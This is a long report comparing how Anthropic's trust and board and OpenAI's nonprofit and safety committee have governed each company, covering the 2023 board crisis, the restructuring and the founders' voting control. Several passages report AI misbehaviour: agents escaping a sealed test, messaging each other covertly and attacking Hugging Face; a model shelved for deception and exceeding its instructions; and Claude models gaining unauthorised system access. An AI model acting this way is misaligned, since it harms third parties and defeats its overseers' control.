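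The founders need somebody in one of the trust's seats to get a fourth ally on the board. Suppose the director in the designated seat agrees with them, and the trust tries to remove him without alleging misconduct. If the nominating committee refuses and the employees vote to keep him, the founders have four of the seven votes and the trust has lost its majority, even though its Class T share is unchanged.

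This is probably the clearest way for founders and employees to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz says they can. But according to the Chinese summary, the founders cannot call an employee vote themselves, and the rule does not cover the other three trust directors. Employees can protect a director or reject a candidate, but the trust still makes the nomination, so the founders can keep an ally in the seat more easily than they can put one there.

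Public shareholders would have the decisive vote only if no four founders voted together. Holders of a majority of Class A shares could use their separate class vote to block a charter amendment that singled them out for worse treatment, but not to stop a risky release or elect a safety-minded director.

The founders might also be able to block the abolition of the trust, and they would need fewer votes to do so if abolition required a larger majority. Their Class A shares, if counted, would give them a substantial part of that vote. Each founder owned about 240 million of these shares. Together they held roughly a tenth of the company, and about 15% of Class A excluding the shares of Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund. Their Class A shares would also raise their total in a general vote to around 58%, though this figure will fall as they give shares away.

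### The unpublished agreements

In early October 2026, three agreements that affect control of Anthropic were still private. The trust agreement sets the trustees' powers and, loops infers, the terms on which others can remove them. The trust also appears to be party to a separate voting agreement, which could require it to choose directors in certain ways. The third, an investors' rights agreement, probably gave some powers to the director whom the preferred shareholders elected.

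The charter before the listing defined "founder" by reference to the voting agreement, one of these private documents. When only founders may share control of half the general vote, that definition determines who can belong to the controlling group.

Loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust and voting agreements because the public has an interest in who governs powerful AI, and thought the stock market listing might lead to their release. By then, the criticism had spread beyond specialist forums. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque.

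Private companies usually keep their shareholder agreements confidential, so Anthropic's early secrecy was not unusual. But few private companies have asked the public to rely on such an agreement for protection. A prospectus can summarize the main terms in the company's own words, but trustees must follow the agreement itself.

### The case for the design and the case against

The argument that Anthropic's structure resists capture is strongest when the threat is investors who want quick profits. They cannot elect a majority of directors, however many shares they buy, and Anthropic's largest partners have no general vote. The trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, and the founders have enough votes to resist a campaign for faster releases. The employee vote could also restrain a trust that picked a plainly unsuitable director. Employees know more about the company's work than most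 outsiders, and the vote would let them object without threatening a walkout.

The same arrangements look less reassuring if it is the founders who change their minds. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic largely as they like for as long as they hold the Class F share. Popular AI says the structure may protect long-term research from impatient investors while giving a few people authority over safety and access. Outsiders cannot gradually buy a majority, because new Class A shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%.

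The employee vote is also a doubtful protection for the mission. TechCrunch compared it to the 2023 employee revolt at OpenAI and suggested that Anthropic had made this kind of employee power permanent. A formal vote is more orderly than a threat to resign. But employees who own Class A shares would gain from a higher share price, and they may admire the founders who hired them. If the trust tried to slow the company down, the trust's fate could depend on people with strong personal reasons to oppose the slowdown. Employees who joined because of Anthropic's mission might still support the trust, so the vote could also restrain founders who lost their staff's confidence.

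The trustees themselves are the other uncertainty. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says trustees should bring expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Of the four in office in October, one ran a global health charity, one led a national security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve, and one taught physics at Harvard. That experience could make them good judges of people and institutions, but they may need independent technical advice to challenge the company's researchers.

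Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, thought the shareholders' failsafe made reckless trustees less dangerous at Anthropic but timid ones more likely. The new structure probably strengthens both effects. Founders and employees can now restrain the trust through one board seat, without assembling a huge majority of shareholders. Trustees who fear losing that seat have another reason to avoid a fight.

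The documents are less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model, which may be the most important decision. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on whether to release a model. The board has general authority over the company and could presumably order them to stop. But the trust can influence the decision only through its directors, who would first have to learn of the danger and then stay united against the founders.

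## How OpenAI's nonprofit control worked in practice

OpenAI is the longest-running case of a charity trying to control an AI developer. The charity's board has always had the formal power to choose who runs the business, but employees and Microsoft gained a great deal of actual power over it. The board clashed with them in November 2023, and OpenAI, its investors and state officials then spent two years fighting over new rules.

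### From donations to Microsoft's servers

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity funded by donations. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's research came to need. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, moved its staff there and gave them a stake in future profits. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their money or less and told them to see an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out how generous the cap was, since at 100 times its investment Microsoft could have received up to $1.3 trillion.

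Much of Microsoft's money reportedly came as credit for its own cloud computing service, which OpenAI used to train and run its models. Altman told an interviewer that losing access to those servers would practically paralyse OpenAI. Microsoft therefore had great influence over the company even though it had no vote in choosing the board.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors, and their legal duty was to the charity's mission. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of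 Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

The directors gave no details. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed them to take Altman back, but on Sunday night the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there.

On Monday employees threatened in an open letter to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They said the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

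The directors may have been right about the law, since the charity existed to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company. But staff who moved to Microsoft would have continued the same work without a charity overseeing them, so Microsoft's offer undermined the best argument for letting the company collapse.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. After the dismissal, some investors started to pull out, and some considered valuing their shares at zero. Once Altman was back, the sale went ahead and closed in February 2024.

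The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman would stay off the new board at first, and a law firm would investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the full report. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He then rejoined the board.

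In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not close to Altman. Many early accounts had described the dismissal as a sudden quarrel over safety. Sutskever had also written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He described the dismissal itself as rushed and the board as inexperienced. His testimony suggests that the directors had thought for a long time about whether to act but had given little thought to the immediate aftermath.

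### Why the board lost

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. A bidder might offer 110 for shares worth 100 because it plans to raise profits by polluting more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution but owns one share in a million knows his choice will not decide the outcome, so he feels little responsibility for it and takes the extra 10. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and start polluting before a bidder appears. One remedy is to move power from shareholders to a protected board, as OpenAI did.

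According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Neither had many dispersed shareholders at the time. Instead, they gave valuable stakes to employees and computing suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders" and who could also halt the company by leaving. An ordinary investor who disliked Altman's dismissal could only complain or try to sell, but OpenAI's researchers could leave together for Microsoft, which had the money to hire them and the computers they needed.

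The chapter also suggests that nonprofit control made the board's position worse. The directors did not answer to shareholders and had little contact with daily work, so they may not have foreseen how employees and Microsoft would react. Public benefit corporation status would probably not have helped, because it changes directors' legal duties but not the company's dependence on its staff and suppliers.

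The chapter "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI. Employees may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have admired Altman, resented an unexplained decision or believed that the board was harming the mission. Better preparation, a public explanation and a respected successor might have won over employees who were confused or angry, but would have done less to persuade those who stood to lose millions of dollars. Almost everyone signed the same letter, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees had each motive.

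### The attempt to end nonprofit control

Investors then pushed OpenAI to change its structure. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into the company on terms that let them ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would take over the business, leaving the charity with shares but no control. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

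The charity's own directors had the formal power to refuse this plan, but they supported it, and the resistance came from outside. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets that gave the charity control. The board rejected the offer, but the bid made it harder to defend a low valuation of the charity's stake. In April former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates published an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and many California charities campaigned against it. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control, and credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general for the decision.

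When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted the final plan that October, he said his office had investigated for a year and a half. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), it had won concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping OpenAI in the state. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 commitments across the agreements with the two states. In return, the attorneys general let OpenAI abolish the cap on profits, end the charity's special claim to artificial general intelligence and keep two boards with almost the same members. Investors got most of the money they wanted but not control of the board.

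The attorneys general succeeded where the 2023 board failed largely because OpenAI needed to avoid a lawsuit from them. Billions of dollars depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and a suit by either state could have delayed it for years. Public pressure also helped, though nobody outside the negotiations can say how much. The attorneys general lost most of their leverage once they dropped their objections.

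### Musk's lawsuit runs out of time

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charity he helped fund and enriched themselves. The case reached a federal jury in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk vowed to appeal, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reported.

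The jury ruled against Elon Musk because of a three-year time limit and did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. The verdict therefore does not show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

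Musk's lawsuit shows why it is difficult to stop gradual change through the courts. A donor who sues over an early, small step can show little harm, but one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline for suing. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public interest, since he owned a rival AI company and stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

### What the safety committee did

The charity's strongest remaining power is over safety. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, but he left that September. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. By February 2025, it could also delay a release until OpenAI had resolved the committee's concerns, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

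The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the charity's power has changed what OpenAI does. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management may have accepted the delays because they were short and cost the company little.

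A much harder test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. About 1,200 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, found a way to message each other that OpenAI had not intended. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal passwords and private code.

OpenAI had received warnings. Not For Private Gain says staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. It did not realise that its own models were behind the attack until about a week afterwards, when Hugging Face had already made it public.

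Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it did not, the charity had the power to act but lacked the information. If it did and let the tests continue, it showed poor judgement. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented the incident. The committee is now overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the attack, and California's attorney general is conducting his own.

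### Did OpenAI keep its promises to the states?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on all 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant with five, presumed compliant with eight, potentially noncompliant with three, and partly compliant with one. The other three were uncertain or too early to judge. The group opposed the restructuring, so its failure to find a clear breach counts in OpenAI's favour. But "presumed" compliance usually meant there was no public evidence either way.

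| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The charity can appoint and remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still holds its special shares |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about two formal requests |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings before it |
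| The company gives the charity the staff it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of anyone hired to support oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only manager on the board, but most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the industry |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | Too early to judge | No report by September |

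The lack of staff may be the most serious of these problems, since the committee's members work only part-time. Asked whether the charity had its own safety researchers, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the charity's leaders expect to rely on the company's experts, whom the committee is supposed to check, but it doesn't prove that the charity has given up oversight.

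Not For Private Gain also argues that OpenAI is weakening its safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a new framework to comply with California and European law. The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it omits the older promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of danger. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, which gives OpenAI a reason to leave its more demanding promises out of it. OpenAI replies that the older rules remain "the foundation" of its approach and go beyond what the law requires. The older rules may still apply, but OpenAI's strongest promises would then depend mainly on the charity to enforce them.

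The OpenAI Foundation strengthened its board on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on making AI follow human intentions until 2021. He became the second of its directors to have no vote on the company's board, and he also joined the safety committee. The foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano is well known for his concern about catastrophic risk, so his appointment is evidence against the prediction that self-perpetuating boards avoid critics. However, it came during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack and shortly before a deadline the states had set.

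Nine of the charity's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year since the restructuring. Six votes make a majority, so these nine can outvote Kolter and Christiano whenever six of them agree.

Some of them also have personal interests in OpenAI's business. Evidence from the Musk case showed that Altman held more than $2 billion of stakes in about nine companies that dealt with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this self-dealing. All three could gain from the contract, but their shareholdings don't prove that OpenAI overpaid or that they made the decision. Having the same directors on both boards does the most harm here, because an independent board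 could examine both questions.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

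The decision looked expensive. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and another incident could have cost more than a missed launch. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, so it did not have to write off all its work.

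It is still unclear who made the decision. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, by Jackson and CBS News, attributes it to OpenAI as a whole, without specifying whether the safety committee, the board or management made it. Jain's explanation doesn't settle the question, because an executive would probably have explained the decision whoever made it.

If the committee stopped the release against management's wishes, this would be the strongest evidence so far that the charity can put safety ahead of revenue. If management acted alone, we learn about the executives' judgement but little about the charity. Executives might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it. The charity's power would then have influenced the decision without anyone using it, but outsiders could not distinguish this from ordinary caution. OpenAI could settle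 the question by publishing the committee's decisions.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice but should not have been the one to make it, because its rivals may not be as careful. This supports government control of releases, which even a fully independent nonprofit could not replace.

### Three readings of the record

Neither investors nor employees gained lasting control of OpenAI, though in 2023 they forced out most of the directors who had opposed them, and in 2025 investors got rid of the profit cap. Employees have no special vote, and Microsoft cannot choose the board. The directors who sit on both boards, including Altman, did gain a secure position, and they have the kind of control that capture requires. It is much less certain that they use it for their own ends, since they have accepted some delays for safety while keeping business interests that conflict with their role.

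Fried and Reiter's view that the guardians overreached applies more to how the board dismissed Altman than to the decision itself. The directors had serious concerns about his honesty and a clear right to act, but they made a mistake by acting without an explanation or a plan to keep the staff. Even if the directors were wrong about Altman, employees and Microsoft got the decision reversed within five days without any failsafe in the charter. This weakens the case for giving shareholders another way to overrule the guardians, though a formal vote might have been less chaotic.

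The evidence since 2025 best fits the view that OpenAI's nonprofit was weakened but kept some control. The attorneys general prevented the nonprofit from losing its power over the board, and the nonprofit's safety committee has used its power to delay releases. The nonprofit's control seems strongest over single, visible decisions, such as whether to launch a model. It seems much weaker over internal tests, safety staffing and contracts with directors' other companies, because the people who run OpenAI decide what the nonprofit sees of them.

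## How Anthropic's trust and board worked in practice

Anthropic has had no public fight for control like OpenAI's in November 2023. The evidence on its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) comes mostly from appointments, vacancies, and a few decisions in 2026 that cost the company money or could have.

### A majority that lasted weeks

Anthropic's board had five members when the company announced the trust in 2023. Morley and colleagues described how the trust was to elect one of them, then two, then three, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed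 by the trust now made up a majority. This was more than a year ahead of the deadline, though the board had grown to seven by then, so a majority took four directors instead of three.

This majority lasted less than seven weeks. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October. loops speculates that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

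Anthropic loosened its safety policy and refused the Defense Department's demands in February, and it limited the release of its Mythos model in early April, all before Narasimhan arrived. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the company's plan for the founders' special votes emerged in August and September, both after Kreps had left. None of these events fell in the weeks when the trust's directors outnumbered the others. With three of six directors, they could block a proposal only by forcing a tie, which the chief executive could usually break.

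### Who has served as a trustee

The trust has been short of members too. It has places for five trustees but has not had five since December 2023.

| Trustee | Time on the trust | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND | 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 to April 2024 | To join the US government's AI Safety Institute |
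| Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 | Still serving |
| Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank | Since June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026 | To become an Anthropic executive |
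| Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist | Since October 2026 | Still serving |

Anthropic (2026) reported that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Trustees can renew each other's one-year terms indefinitely, so the end of a term doesn't explain why the two left when they did. Both praised the company's leaders as they left, and Robinson wrote that the leaders' commitment to safety had endured as the company grew.

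Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. After less than seven months on the trust, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. While he was a trustee, the trust elected two of Anthropic's directors. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with Anthropic to get the job. But future trustees will know that such jobs are possible, and any who hope for one will have a reason not to annoy the founders. Genoa made its podestà stay away for several years after his term, partly to prevent this temptation.

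The appointments are mixed evidence on whether a body that chooses its own members keeps choosing similar people. Several of the first trustees were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Later trustees came from foreign policy, law, economics and physics, so the trust has not stayed within one school of thought. But it has not replaced its technical specialist in AI safety, Christiano, who left in 2024 and now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's charity.

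Before he joined the trust, Stubbs advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and helped it get access to AI models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This tie to Anthropic is much weaker than owning shares. Still, the trustees consult the company before choosing new trustees, so people the company already knows and likes probably have an advantage.

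### What the trustees see

Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings, where they advise on policy and safety, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Attending means they don't have to rely entirely on what their directors tell them. Their pay doesn't rise with the share price, but it gives them a personal reason to stay. The risk to their independence is limited because their fellow trustees, not the executives, decide whether to renew their terms.

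Anthropic does not publish minutes of the trust's meetings, and outsiders don't know how often the trustees meet without executives present. Under the safety policy in force until February 2026, before releasing a model that had reached a new level of danger, management had to send its decision and the supporting reports to the board and the trust. The policy did not give the trustees a veto over the release.

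Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, while according to the October prospectus it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be accurate if the trust blocks decisions through its directors, but those directors did not have a majority for most of 2026.

The trustees also need to hear about problems early. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Outsiders can't tell when the trustees learned of them, or when OpenAI's safety committee learned of the attack on Hugging Face.

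### Loosening the safety policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release more powerful models unless it had safety measures to match, even if it had to stop work. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker one. It would publish safety goals for itself and regular reports on the risks of its models, but it would commit to delaying development only if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

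The old policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust. The board reportedly approved this change unanimously, so the three directors elected by the trust must have supported it. The trustees' advice is not public.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on. The company also argued that tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, and that governments had not passed rules to bind every developer. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, worried that without fixed limits the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

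This looks more like mission drift than capture, because different leaders facing the same rivals might well have made the same change. It also fits the theory that a promise no one enforces lasts only while it is easy to keep. The trustees gain nothing from faster releases, so they should have been better placed than anyone else at Anthropic to resist commercial pressure. They may have sincerely believed that a careful developer should not let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic will probably always have a rival, so the same argument could justify loosening the policy again.

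### Refusing the Defense Department

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million. The contract's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

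Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label threatened more than one contract, because military suppliers might also have to stop using Claude in their defence work.

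Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law. Anthropic was still challenging the blacklisting in August, according to Dastin.

Amodei issued the public refusal, and Goldblatt credits him rather than the company's structure. The board presumably supported him, since it could have ordered him to settle. It's unclear whether the trust did anything. The structure may have helped indirectly, because investors who wanted a compromise could not elect a board that would accept one. But the episode shows only that a willing chief executive could resist, and we don't know whether the trust would have made an unwilling one do so.

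Within three days, the same leaders weakened one promise and kept another at considerable risk. One possible reason is that the limits on military use were specific. Anyone who read a new contract allowing mass surveillance would have known that Anthropic had backed down, whereas the old safety policy depended heavily on the company's own judgement of its models. Two decisions are too few to prove this explanation, but the contrast is consistent with the studies of audits, which apply best to promises that an outsider can check.

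### Mythos, held back and then withdrawn

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair important programs first. The trustees reportedly had a say in this decision.

Management's decision to limit the release after consulting the trustees is the best sign so far that the trust has influenced a release, but it is weak evidence that the trust can stop one. Executives had good reasons of their own to be careful, since a wave of cyberattacks using Claude would have been a disaster for the company. The limited release also impressed large customers. Outsiders cannot tell what the trustees added without knowing what management proposed before consulting them.

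On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Dastin reports that the directive cited national security and banned Anthropic from selling the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreigners.

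No charter could have prevented this, because no founder, trustee or director at Anthropic can override an export order. A government might use this power to stop a captured company from going ahead with a dangerous release, or to punish a company that had refused its demands. An order that cites national security can look much the same in either case. Lin's ruling shows that courts can sometimes restrain the government, but a company may lose weeks of sales before a judge decides.

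The threat has already affected Anthropic's staffing. Cuéllar's new job includes finding common ground with the Trump administration. When the company filed to list its shares, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave the administration as much prominence as the founders' voting power.

### How the founders got their votes

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's founders had lost most of their ownership through share sales or dilution. Dario Amodei held about 2% of the company. On 18 August Weinberg and Pau reported that Anthropic was preparing special voting shares for him and his co-founders, who had never had extra votes. By late September the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1%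 voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) added that employees would get shares with tie-breaking votes on some issues. The new rules took effect with the listing in November.

The listing looks like a critical juncture because Anthropic had to rewrite its charter anyway, investors were eager to buy, and the new rules could last for decades.

Anthropic's filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, justified the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". People familiar with the plan told Weinberg and Pau that the votes would protect the founders from outside shareholders. This only partly explains the votes, because the trust already had the right to elect most of the board, so no investor could have taken over the board. According to Weinberg and Pau, Anthropic also meant the new votes to balance the trust's powers.

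The trust's directors could probably have stopped the plan. The board had to propose the new charter, and in September they held three of its six filled seats. Amodei normally broke ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, and he had an obvious one here. If all three had voted against the plan, it should have failed, so at least one of them must have supported it or stood aside.

The trustees presumably also had a separate vote, because the new charter weakened their share's special rights by restricting their choice of one director. The trust had only three members from 4 August to 21 October. If the trustees decided during that period, two of them would have been enough to settle the vote.

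Little is public about who negotiated for each side or whether the trust asked for anything in return. The trust kept its right to a majority of the board, with no expiry date, but accepted a restriction on one of its four seats and a new group of voters with more formal power than any shareholder had held before.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq did not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent. This allowed Anthropic to put a founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as KSL reports. The committee has a say over the restricted seat and, as Zinner notes, receives advance notice of new trustees.

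Outside investors lost the one board seat reserved for them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports critics' objection that the founders' votes and the trust together leave public shareholders little say over strategy. KSL reports that after the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. If each group contains one of the three directors whom shareholders elect, replacing all three will take three annual elections.

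Investors bought the shares anyway, and past returns gave them some reason to. According to Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes more easily, so the votes may not have caused the difference. The returns also don't measure whether the companies served a public purpose.

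People who owned no shares had the least say. No official could bargain for them the way two attorneys general did when OpenAI restructured. The securities regulator checks whether a company has told investors the truth about its structure, not whether the structure is good for humanity.

### Suppliers become shareholders

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, as Zinner describes. All seven received shares without ordinary voting rights.

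Their influence comes from contracts instead. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Suppose the board wants to delay a risky model, and the delay would make the company miss a revenue target. Google would not have to vote against the delay or even mention it, because the directors would know that the company might lose the money for next year's computers.

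The November sale reduced this pressure. Google paid about $10 billion for its new shares, which halved the funding Anthropic could still request, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic received that money at once instead of having to meet conditions for it. AMD similarly paid $2.5 billion of a $5 billion commitment that had depended on installing its chips.

Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of shares. Its $42 billion of notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If none of the interest is paid, the debt doubles in about eight years. Borrowing this way would ease the pressure to earn revenue now but increase it later, possibly under directors who had no part in the decision.

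Anthropic has tried to limit its partners' influence. Rijo reports that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the listing, though, so the cap must have exceptions or apply to something narrower than total stock. Rijo also found that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities, so giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up the votes.

### Agreement, influence or weakness

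The trust has never publicly overruled Anthropic's management. This may be because the trustees and founders agree, which would not be surprising, since the company chose the first trustees and still advises on new ones. The trustees may also change decisions privately before anyone announces them, or they may know that they have little power.

Sceptics usually give too little weight to influence exercised in private. The trust appointed Narasimhan and Liddell, the only two members of the board's safety and risk committee, to the board. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays, but the public learned this only because the committee's chair testified in Musk's lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees have not faced similar questions at a trial. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies have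 to publish so little about it.

The simplest explanation for the February decisions is that the trustees and the founders agreed. The trust's directors apparently voted for the new safety policy, and trustees committed to the mission would have had little reason to oppose the stand against the Defense Department. We can't tell from either episode what would happen if the trustees and the founders disagreed.

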